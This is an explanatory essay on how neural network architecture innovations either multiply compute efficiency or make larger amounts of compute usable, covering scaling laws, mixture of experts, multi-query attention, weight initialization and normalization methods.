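# Enabling contributions and efficiency multipliers in the progress of neural network architectures

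## What is the difference between making compute usable and making it go further?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. Since about 2012, neural networks have become far better at recognising images and producing text. Over that time, developers used much more computation for training and found better methods. Some of these methods let developers reach the same result with less computation. Others let a training run use more computation than before without breaking down or ceasing to improve. The first effect is easier to measure, and most published figures on algorithmic progress measure it, but several researchers think the second mattered more.

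### Training, compute and scaling laws

Most of the evidence concerns language models. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. For each batch of training text, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

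Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. The usual estimate is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and four to compute the gradient. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the smaller of the two original transformer models of 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* mentions training runs of about 10^26 FLOP today, about thirty million times as much as that 2017 model.

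When a method works well, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula that fits the curve. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

Here E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the height of the curve, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the rest of the loss falls. Suppose α is 0.1. Ten times the compute then multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, and halving it takes 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times the compute. When improvement requires this much compute, a method that saves half of it is valuable, but it matters even more whether a method can use a thousand times more compute at all.

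The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading network for text before 2017. It reads a sequence one token at a time, carrying a fixed-size memory from each step to the next. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a computer cannot work on all the steps at once. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets each position in a sequence draw directly on the others through an operation called attention, so training can process all the positions in parallel.

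The other two inventions concern a network's layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a signal can bypass the layer unchanged. Without such a path, the signal tends to fade or explode after many layers. Normalization rescales the numbers passing through a layer to a standard size, which helps keep them in the range where training works.

### The two kinds of contribution

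An efficiency multiplier is an innovation that reaches the same loss with a fixed fraction of the compute. Every method has, at least in principle, a compute ceiling, beyond which it gains little or nothing from additional compute. An enabling contribution is an innovation that raises this ceiling, so that a training run can put more compute to productive use.

Two hypothetical methods illustrate the difference. One halves the compute needed to reach any given loss. The other makes no difference to small runs, but without it any compute past 10^20 FLOP is wasted. The table shows the result of using each method at three compute budgets, measured as the compute the original method would need to reach the same loss if it had no 10^20 FLOP ceiling.

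| Budget (FLOP) | Original method | Halving method only | Ceiling removed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 10^20 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 10^22 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 |

A developer with 10^19 FLOP benefits from the halving method but not from removing the ceiling, so an experimenter who tested both at that size would keep the first and discard the second. With 10^22 FLOP, removing the ceiling is worth a factor of 100, while the halving method is still worth a factor of 2.

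Researchers usually compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute exceeds what a newer method needs for the same performance. The halving method has a gain of 2 at every loss the original can reach. But the unblocked method has no finite gain at the loss it reaches with 10^22 FLOP, because the original method could not reach that loss with any amount of compute.

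Compute can go to waste in several ways. The loss may stop falling, or the run may diverge, meaning the loss rises and does not come back down. Or the run may never happen, because the model does not fit into the memory of the available chips or because training would take decades. A FLOP count does not reveal either obstacle, so a method might need fewer operations than any rival to reach the same loss and still be useless for a large run.

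Real innovations rarely fit neatly into one category. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 14-fold reduction in the operations needed to train one image classifier to a given accuracy, thanks to batch normalization, an early form of normalization. By that figure, the technique looks like an efficiency multiplier. But Hernandez and Brown could not get a different classifier to learn at all without it, though they suspected that carefully chosen starting values would have solved the problem. Returns to compute can also diminish gradually instead of stopping at a fixed ceiling. And some innovations provide a larger gain as compute grows, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses that gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

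### Who has drawn the distinction

An early version of this distinction appears in a memo that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote around 2017 and had not published by 2023. The memo set out what Amodei called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis and listed seven things that matter for progress. Most were ingredients, such as the amount of compute and the quantity and quality of data, but some were obstacles to remove. Amodei's example of an obstacle was the LSTM, which cannot look back over a whole text, so the compute "doesn't flow". In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that algorithmic advances only remove hindrances in older architectures, rather than making compute more powerful. Amodei replied, "That's a little how I think about it."

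In a second interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei named normalization and numerical stability last on the list. His two recollections differ on some items, so the memo is better evidence of an attitude than of a worked-out theory.

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, made a more explicit argument in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They argued that this figure probably leaves out most of the progress, because savings can be measured only once somebody has built a system with the capability in question. AlexNet was more accurate than any earlier system, and the 44-fold figure doesn't include whatever made that possible. Their other example is DQN, a game-playing program from 2013. They wrote that simply scaling it up until it played Go as well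 as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more.

Hernandez and Brown present the figure of a thousand as a guess. They argue more formally that algorithmic progress, traced back far enough, begins from brute-force search, and that the saving relative to brute force is astronomical. This argument is sound and shows that the saving has no natural upper limit, but it doesn't help estimate how much compute any particular invention saves. Hernandez and Brown also use a single scale throughout, treating a new capability as a very large saving of compute. They note that such a comparison can yield an astronomical number without much meaning, and in those cases they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

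Sanderson and colleagues (2025) call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at small scale but helps a great deal at large scale. Josephson (2025), one of the same researchers, acknowledges in a companion piece, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the reality is "messier" than these two categories and that dependence on compute is a matter of degree. This distinction is similar to the one between multipliers and enabling contributions, but not identical. For example, a method whose advantage over its predecessor grows from 6-fold to 30-fold with scale is compute-dependent even if the predecessor never stops improving.

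The most general statement comes from the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge, in August 2026. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), scaling is "not an operation but a regime". Making a model bigger is an easy experiment, and in most set-ups it fails. Smooth returns appear only once five conditions hold well enough that none of them is the bottleneck:

- The training objective must reward ever closer prediction of the data, with no way to lower the loss by cheating.
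- The data must have structure that a model can go on learning for a very long time.
- The architecture must be able to express that structure while its signals and gradients stay stable as it grows.
- The optimizer must keep lowering the loss without destabilising the run.
- The hardware and software must be able to carry out training at the intended size.

Each condition becomes harder to meet as runs grow, so developers have to meet it repeatedly. Millidge uses this to explain why the field took so long to discover scaling, and concludes that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove or delay whatever blocks further scaling. Lowering the loss a little at a fixed number of parameters and FLOP is secondary. Methods that let a run use more compute also become more important as the supply of compute grows. This is how Millidge interprets Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the thesis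 that general methods that exploit compute win in the long run.

Millidge describes much of this as "vibes" and tacit knowledge from training models, and warns that some details may be wrong. His first-hand account is some evidence, particularly of how many ways there are to fail, but it doesn't measure how much any one bottleneck slowed progress.

Patel returned to the idea in September 2026, writing with Han for the Dwarkesh Podcast. In small training runs, they had found that better data saved more compute than better model designs, but they warned against concluding that work on models had mattered little. They argued that its main contribution was "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place". As models and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow to finish. Much research on models has consisted of easing these problems.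 Patel and Han compared the result to a container ship, which need not be faster than a sailboat but carries thousands of tons without capsizing. Their own runs stopped at 10^19 FLOP, where few of these problems would arise, so the experiment does not test the claim, which is their interpretation of what it could not detect.

FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that moves less data in and out of a chip's memory, shows how far the two vocabularies differ. Patel and Han list it among the innovations that made more compute usable, while Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-independent because it also helps small models. Both can be right, since a saving that is helpful but not essential for a short text on one chip may determine whether a run with very long texts is feasible.

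### Progress as a single multiplier

A rival description treats every improvement as a factor by which compute goes further. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), calls these factors "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 2, a developer can spend $5 million to reach a score that used to cost $10 million. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes ones of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. Amodei also spoke of obstacles to the flow of compute, so one person can evidently use both descriptions.

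The research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as the efficiency gain times the physical training compute. Much of the appeal of expressing progress as an efficiency multiplier is that the number can be used in further calculations. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and obtained a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. Forecasters can also convert multipliers into yearly rates and extrapolate them; in 2025, Amodei guessed a factor of about 4 a year. Because multipliers add on a logarithmic scale, progress can be divided into shares. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Efficiency gains can be measured by comparing the compute of an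 older and a newer model with the same performance, without knowing what each invention contributed.

All of this assumes, as Epoch AI states openly, that the old and new curves of performance against compute are parallel, so that the gain is the same at every level of compute. A compute ceiling breaks this assumption because one of the curves goes flat. In the invented example above, the gain from removing the ceiling is a factor of 1 at 10^20 FLOP, 100 at 10^22 and 10,000 at 10^24. An analyst who watched budgets grow through that range would record rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the ceiling was removed.

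## How can one tell which kind an innovation is?

When the old and new loss curves are not parallel, the compute-equivalent gain varies with compute. Gundlach and colleagues write it as f(C), defined so that if the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^19, then f(10^20) = 5. How f changes as C grows is the best single clue to which kind an innovation is, though it can mislead.

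### Three shapes of gain

Suppose the loss is E + a × C^(−α) with the old method and E + b × C^(−β) with the new one. The irreducible loss E is the same for both. The new method with C/f(C) matches the old method with C when

a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f(C))^(−β).

Solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

When the two exponents are equal, the power of C in f(C) is zero, so f is constant and the innovation is a fixed multiplier. For example, if both exponents are 0.08 and b is 17% smaller than a, f(C) is (1/0.83)^(1/0.08), or about 10, at every scale.

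When the new method has a better exponent, the gain grows with compute. For example, if α = 0.08, β = 0.10 and b = 2.09a, then f(C) = 10^(−3.2) × C^0.2, so every hundred-thousandfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 10. The two curves cross at 10^16 FLOP. Below that, f is less than 1 and the old method is better. Real exponents can differ by this much. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, which makes f grow as C^0.28.

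A ceiling needs separate treatment, because the old method's loss no longer follows a power law. In the earlier example of a ceiling at 10^20 FLOP, f is 1 up to that point. Beyond it, the new method needs only 10^20 FLOP to match any run of the old one, so f(C) = C/10^20, which grows in proportion to C.

| Old method's compute C (FLOP) | f(C), fixed multiplier | f(C), better exponent | f(C), ceiling on the old method |
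|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10^26 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At 10^21 FLOP all three gains are 10, so one could not tell these innovations apart from an experiment at that scale alone. On a graph with logarithmic axes, f has a slope of 0 for the fixed multiplier, 0.2 for the better exponent and 1 for the ceiling. A slope of 1 means that extra compute no longer improves the old method, so the new method needs no additional compute to match it.

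The comparison also depends on which method's budget it starts from. The function f starts from the old method's budget. If the new method is instead given 10^21 FLOP, the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to match it with the fixed multiplier and about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP with the better exponent. With the ceiling, no amount is enough, and Gundlach and colleagues call the gain undefined in this edge case.

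### Growing gains without a ceiling

A gain that grows with scale does not always come from an enabling contribution. A clear example is a change in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model and relatively little into more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have 1.2 trillion parameters and be trained on 140 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, but would have 41 billion parameters and be trained on 4 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's.

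Gundlach and colleagues assume Chinchilla's scaling law is correct and calculate how much compute its rule saves over Kaplan's. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. Although the gain depends strongly on scale, developers could still make use of more compute under Kaplan's rule. By the same formulas, a developer who followed it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would cut the part of the loss above E by a third. Switching to Chinchilla's rule therefore meant reaching a given loss with much less compute, but it didn't make any previously unusable scale usable. These figures are calculated from a fitted law, not measured in training runs, and nobody knows which rule many historical models followed.

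Conversely, an enabling contribution can fail to show up in f. Suppose a technique spreads a model that is too large for one chip over many chips. For models that fit on one chip, the technique changes neither the operations nor the loss, so f is exactly 1. The old method cannot run larger models, so f is undefined for them. An experimenter who plotted f would see a flat line at 1 and might conclude that the technique was useless.

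### What small experiments can detect

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort innovations into their two classes using experiments and published results. They classed the transformer, mixture of experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention as compute-dependent. In sparse attention, each position draws on only some of the others. They classed layer normalization, FlashAttention and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order, as compute-independent.

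The researchers experimented with nanoGPT, a small open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. They took the baseline's final loss as a target and counted how many steps each variant needed to reach it. If a variant never reached the target, they compared it with the baseline at the variant's best loss instead.

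| Change to the baseline | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
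| FlashAttention, layer normalization and rotary embeddings together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues' main result for compute-independent methods, a combined gain of up to 3.5, comes from the smaller model. The combined gain in the larger model was only 1.8, so these gains were not constant even over this short range. Sparse attention and multi-query attention improved with size, as the framework predicts, but neither reached a gain of 1. Since both sizes trained for the same number of steps, the larger model used only about 2.2 times as much compute, which is too small a difference to show much about what happens over a factor of a million.

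The reported numbers also conflict with each other. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, against the baseline's 3.54. By the stated method, any variant that beats the baseline's loss within the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. The figures for multi-query attention have the same problem, with a smaller difference in loss. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already ahead at 110 million parameters, which would fit the compute-dependent label better than the published gain does. Either way, the experiments are weak evidence for the classification. Josephson acknowledges that the classification rests on combining their results with the literature, not on tests at many scales.

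### Multi-query attention and the choice of yardstick

Multi-query attention raises a more basic difficulty. In ordinary attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each position, then compares each query with the keys of earlier positions to determine how much of each value to use. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own keys and values. During inference (running the trained model), the chip stores all these keys and values and reads them again for every new token. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, which divides the amount of stored data by the number of heads.

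Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention in 2019. In his tests, as Sanderson and colleagues recount, it cut the time taken by the part of the model that generates text from 46 microseconds per token to 3.8, a twelvefold speedup. Training time hardly changed, and the model's predictions became slightly worse. Developers who adopt the technique accept this small increase in loss in return for much faster inference, but a compute-equivalent gain based on training loss reflects only the increase in loss.

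Sanderson and colleagues reply that the technique's training results fit the compute-dependent class regardless of its value in deployment. This defends the label without showing why it matters. Josephson gives a better reason, that memory was a minor concern in the small models of 2019 but became a major one as models grew. But that claim is about inference, so an experiment that measured training loss did not test it. Millidge, in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), writes that a close relative, grouped-query attention, helped extend practical text lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. If that is right, sharing keys and values was an enabling contribution to inference on long texts, even though its gain in training was 1 at best. A classification therefore has to specify both the computation and the outcome it concerns.

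### Mixture of experts, a borderline case

Much of a transformer's computation happens in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces such a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model therefore has far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Compute depends mainly on the active parameters, those the token passes through, so a developer can add experts with little increase in FLOP. A dense model is one without experts.

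Gundlach and colleagues give mixture of experts a constant gain of 2. They took this figure from earlier comparisons, most of which found a gain of 2 or less. They did not measure it themselves because routing and balancing the load among experts are hard to get right in small models. Forethought objects that later studies found a larger gain that grows with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much progress depended on scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues cover innovations only up to 2023, and they acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might depend on scale.

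In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) trained over 100 models and fitted a scaling law to them. They estimate that a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the factor exceeds 40 above 10^25 FLOP. The largest model used in the fit had 3.7 billion total parameters, so the figure for 10^25 FLOP is a long extrapolation.

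The study also explains why Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage would disappear in very large models. They trained every model on the same amount of text, which was too little for the larger models, and a mixture of experts needs longer training to do well. Krajewski and colleagues find that the advantage widens when the amount of data grows with the model, so this one choice in the experimental design reversed the apparent effect of scale.

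In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a smaller estimate. They trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. From their main experiments, which used up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP. To check the prediction, they trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is better evidence than an extrapolation alone, although it tests only one pair of models at one scale.

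The advantage of mixtures of experts can disappear in very small runs. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found, across more than 2,000 training runs, that they consistently failed to beat dense models at 10 or 20 million active parameters, while even poorly configured ones often won from 50 million up. The researchers then trained the 10-million model on 20 times as much data and the 20-million model on 5 times as much, which brought both their compute and their results close to those of the 50-million model. The threshold therefore seems to depend on compute and not on model size alone. This conflicts with the view of Krajewski and colleagues that a well-configured mixture of experts beats a dense model at any compute budget.

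Together, the experiments make a constant gain of 2 hard to defend for current designs. Their estimates of the gain differ, but all show it growing slowly. A rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude is about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute. The formula of Tian and colleagues implies about 25% when the model uses 3% of its experts at a time. On logarithmic axes these are slopes of roughly 0.06 and 0.1, far below the slope of 1 that a ceiling produces. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) recovers the same exponents as for dense models when size is measured in active parameters, but with a routing overhead that shifts the constants. On that account, adding experts may often change the constants more than the exponents.

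Millidge nevertheless calls mixture of experts an obvious case of removing a bottleneck. The largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest mixtures of experts have about 10 trillion. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 6 × 10^13 FLOP per token, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cover only 1.7 trillion tokens, far too few for a model of that size. If the model used 3% of its parameters for each token, the same amount of compute would cover about 55 trillion tokens.

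Mixture of experts raises the limit on how many parameters a developer can train with a given amount of compute, but not necessarily the limit on how much compute a developer can put to use. Without it, a developer could use the 10^26 FLOP to train a smaller dense model, and the loss would keep falling, though each reduction would take much more compute. By the definition used here, mixture of experts is mainly an efficiency gain that grows with scale. FLOP counts somewhat overstate this gain, since the chips still have to store all the experts and move data between them.

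### Hard walls and compounding inefficiencies

Millidge's intuition is that bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and compound with scale until a large enough run can barely progress, so they "are not really hard walls". He offers this to explain why removing a bottleneck often improves the loss in small runs too.

As a simple model, suppose the old method makes productive use of only C/(1 + C/10^20) of any compute C, while the new method uses all of it. The measured gain would then be f(C) = 1 + C/10^20, which is 1.01 at 10^18 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^19, 2 at 10^20 and 101 at 10^22. The gain rises smoothly, but the old method can never do better than the new method does with 10^20 FLOP, which at large scale is the same as a ceiling.

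If most bottlenecks behave this way, experimenters get a warning before a method fails, but a faint one. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, a gain of 1.1 lowers the part of the loss above E by about 1%, which is easy to confuse with the effect of a better learning rate. At 10^19 FLOP, the innovation would look like one of the many small multipliers that companies find regularly. Compounding inefficiency is a plausible description of many bottlenecks, but some give no such warning in the loss. Millidge's own list includes a form of normalization inside attention that barely affects small runs but is, he writes, vital for stable training of large ones. Similarly, a model doesn't train any worse because it almost fills a chip's memory.

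### Tests in practice

The first step in classifying an innovation is to measure its gain at several scales, far enough apart to reveal a slope. One measurement would be enough if f were known to be constant, as Forethought points out, but nobody knows that in advance. Even several measurements can mislead. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from Chinchilla's rule falls from about 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP to 1.0 at 10^19 before it starts to rise. A researcher who tested only that range would have wrongly expected the rule to be useless at larger scales. The innovation and the method it is compared with also both need suitable settings and enough data at each scale, or the comparison repeats the problem in Clark and colleagues' study.

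The next step is to give the old method more compute until it stops improving or fails. The results should include runs that diverge or do not fit in memory, because dropping them hides the limits that an enabling contribution removes. But a failure may be easy to fix. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common optimizer, when each step used more than 128 text sequences. With a smaller batch and settings recommended in recent work, the transformer's scaling exponent was almost the same as with AdamW, the standard optimizer for transformers, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to tuning.

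For this reason, the last test is to compare the innovation with its best substitute. Suppose again that an innovation removes a ceiling at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, its gain over its predecessor is a factor of 10,000. If another available technique removes the same ceiling but needs three times the compute, the innovation saves its users a factor of 3 at any scale, and the large runs would still have gone ahead without it. The innovation is indispensable only if every alternative either fails to remove the ceiling or needs more compute than anyone could afford.

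## What kept neural networks shallow, and what allowed them to become deep?

In 2010, a network with five hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) counted as deep. By the end of 2015, researchers at Microsoft had trained one with 1,202 layers. Depth is useful because each layer can build on what the layers before it have computed, for example by combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Adding layers is also one of the main ways to use more compute on a model, but developers couldn't use compute this way as long as extra layers made networks worse.

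### Why signals fade or explode

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. If every layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by a factor c, then L layers multiply it by c^L. The same happens to the gradient, which training computes backwards from the loss, multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn.

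| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 100 layers | After 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 | 1.7 × 10^−46 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 | 2.5 × 10^41 |

With 10 layers, a different learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) can largely offset a factor of 0.9 or 1.1 per layer. With 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 leaves the earliest layers with almost no gradient, while 1.1 makes their updates enormous. With 1,000 layers, both products fall outside the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the computer records them as zero and infinity.

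### Choosing the starting weights

Training begins from random weights, and their variance determines the factor. Consider one unit of a layer, which computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from n inputs. If the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero, each term has variance Var(w) × E[x²], where E[x²] is the mean square of the inputs. The n terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

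Var(y) = n × Var(w) × E[x²].

The tanh function, a common activation function at the time, is almost a straight line with slope 1 near zero. The unit's output is then about y, and the next layer's E[x²] is about Var(y). Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by n × Var(w), which is 1 if Var(w) = 1/n.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, derived this condition and a matching one for the gradient, where n is instead the number of units in the next layer. The two conditions conflict when layers differ in width, so they proposed a compromise variance of 2/(n_in + n_out), which equals 1/n when the widths are the same. The usual practice had been to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of only 1/(3n), so the signal's variance falls to a third at every layer. The signal's size shrinks about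 16-fold over five layers and would shrink 14-million-fold over 30.

Glorot and Bengio tested tanh networks with five hidden layers. The new starting weights cut the error from 27.2% to 15.6% on synthetic images of shapes, and from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On handwritten digits the difference was only about a tenth of a percentage point. These results show better training at a fixed depth. Glorot and Bengio tried no network with more than five hidden layers, so the case that the new weights would allow deeper networks rested on the formula.

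By 2015 most image classifiers used the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If y is symmetric around zero, ReLU halves its mean square. The factor per layer becomes ½ × n × Var(w), so the weights need a variance of 2/n to keep it at 1. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made this correction. With a variance of 1/n, the signal in a ReLU network shrinks by a factor of √2 at each layer, which is about 2,000-fold over 22 layers and 33,000-fold over 30.

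Their experiments matched this arithmetic. At 14 layers, the two variances gave almost the same final error, 33.8% against 33.9%, on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At 22 layers, both variances worked, but the error began to fall earlier with 2/n. At 30 layers, only the network with 2/n learned anything. The team behind VGG, a 2014 image classifier, had already got around the limit on depth with extra training. They first trained a network with 8 convolutional layers, then used its weights to start deeper ones.

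Yet the 30-layer network had an error of 38.6%, clearly worse than the 14-layer network's 33.8%. Better starting weights had made networks this deep trainable but not useful, so He and colleagues put their extra compute into width. Widening a 22-layer network increased the operations per image from 23 billion to 53 billion (counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation). It cut the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, from 6.3% to 5.7%. So the limit in early 2015 was on depth, and developers could still use more compute in other ways.

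### Batch normalization

Good starting weights set the factor only at the start, and it drifts as training changes the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed correcting the scale at every training step. For each unit, their method works as follows:

1. Collect the unit's values for all the examples in the current batch.
2. Compute the mean and variance of these values.
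3. Subtract the mean from each value and divide by the square root of the variance, after adding a tiny constant to the variance to avoid division by zero.
4. Multiply by a number γ and add a number β, both of which the network learns.

For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have mean 5 and variance 5, so step 3 turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Step 4 lets the network use a different scale if that works better. After training, fixed averages replace the batch's mean and variance, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

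Normalization also makes large learning rates safer. If all of a unit's weights grow tenfold, step 3 cancels the change and the output stays the same, but the gradient for those weights becomes ten times smaller. Weights that have grown too large therefore change more slowly instead of growing uncontrollably.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, an image classifier that reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

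| Network | Learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1× | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 1× | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 5× | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With batch normalization and other changes | 30× | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The 14-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown cite comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone gave a 2.3-fold saving. The rest came from a higher learning rate and several other changes, such as removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. But batch normalization made the higher learning rate possible. Without it, the original Inception's parameters grew to infinity when the learning rate was raised fivefold. So 2.3 is a fair estimate of the saving from adding batch normalization and changing nothing else, and 14 is a fair estimate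 when the training is also redesigned around it.

These savings all come from faster training at a fixed depth. In one other experiment, batch normalization looks more like an enabling contribution, though not one that made networks deeper. When Ioffe and Szegedy replaced ReLU with the older sigmoid function, the network never did better than guessing without batch normalization but reached 69.8% accuracy with it.

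### The dispute over why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed their result to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". As the early layers change during training, the distribution of inputs to later layers shifts, and those layers must keep readjusting. Batch normalization holds the mean and variance of the inputs steady, so on this account the later layers have less to readjust to.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues rejected this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They found that the stability of the input distributions had little to do with the technique's success, and argued instead that batch normalization makes the loss a smoother function of the parameters. The gradient at one point then remains a good guide for some distance around it, so the optimizer can take larger steps. A proposition in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021)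 supports part of this argument by showing that, in certain situations, batch normalization considerably reduces the derivative of the loss with respect to the inputs of the normalized layer. Other researchers have blamed the uncontrolled growth of activations (the numbers that pass between layers) in deep networks without normalization.

Whether batch normalization was an enabling contribution or an efficiency multiplier depends on why it works. A smoother loss allows larger steps at any depth, which would make batch normalization mainly an efficiency multiplier. Growth in activations compounds from layer to layer, so preventing it would raise the limit on depth. Both effects could be real, and the evidence for smoothness does not rule out a separate effect on depth.

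### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of each batch, so it works poorly when batches are small. It is also awkward in recurrent networks, which need separate statistics for each step of a sequence and have none for steps beyond the longest training sequence. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) instead computes the mean and variance over all the units in a layer, separately for each example. The method therefore works with a batch of one and performs the same computation during training and inference.

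In the experiments, layer normalization mainly made training faster. A model that matched images with captions reached its best result in 60% of the time it took without layer normalization. An image-generating model learned almost twice as fast, but its final loss was only slightly better, at 82.1 against 82.4. The technique also suited long sequences. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a signal can fade or explode over 700 steps much as it can over 700 layers. On handwriting sequences of about that length, layer normalization saved compute by reaching a comparable result much faster. Batch normalization still worked better in convolutional image classifiers.

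Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, simplified the method further. Their RMSNorm omits the subtraction of the mean and divides each value by the root mean square of the layer's values:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n),

where gᵢ is a learned scale. They reasoned that layer normalization succeeds because it makes a layer insensitive to the scale of its inputs and weights, and that centring the values adds little.

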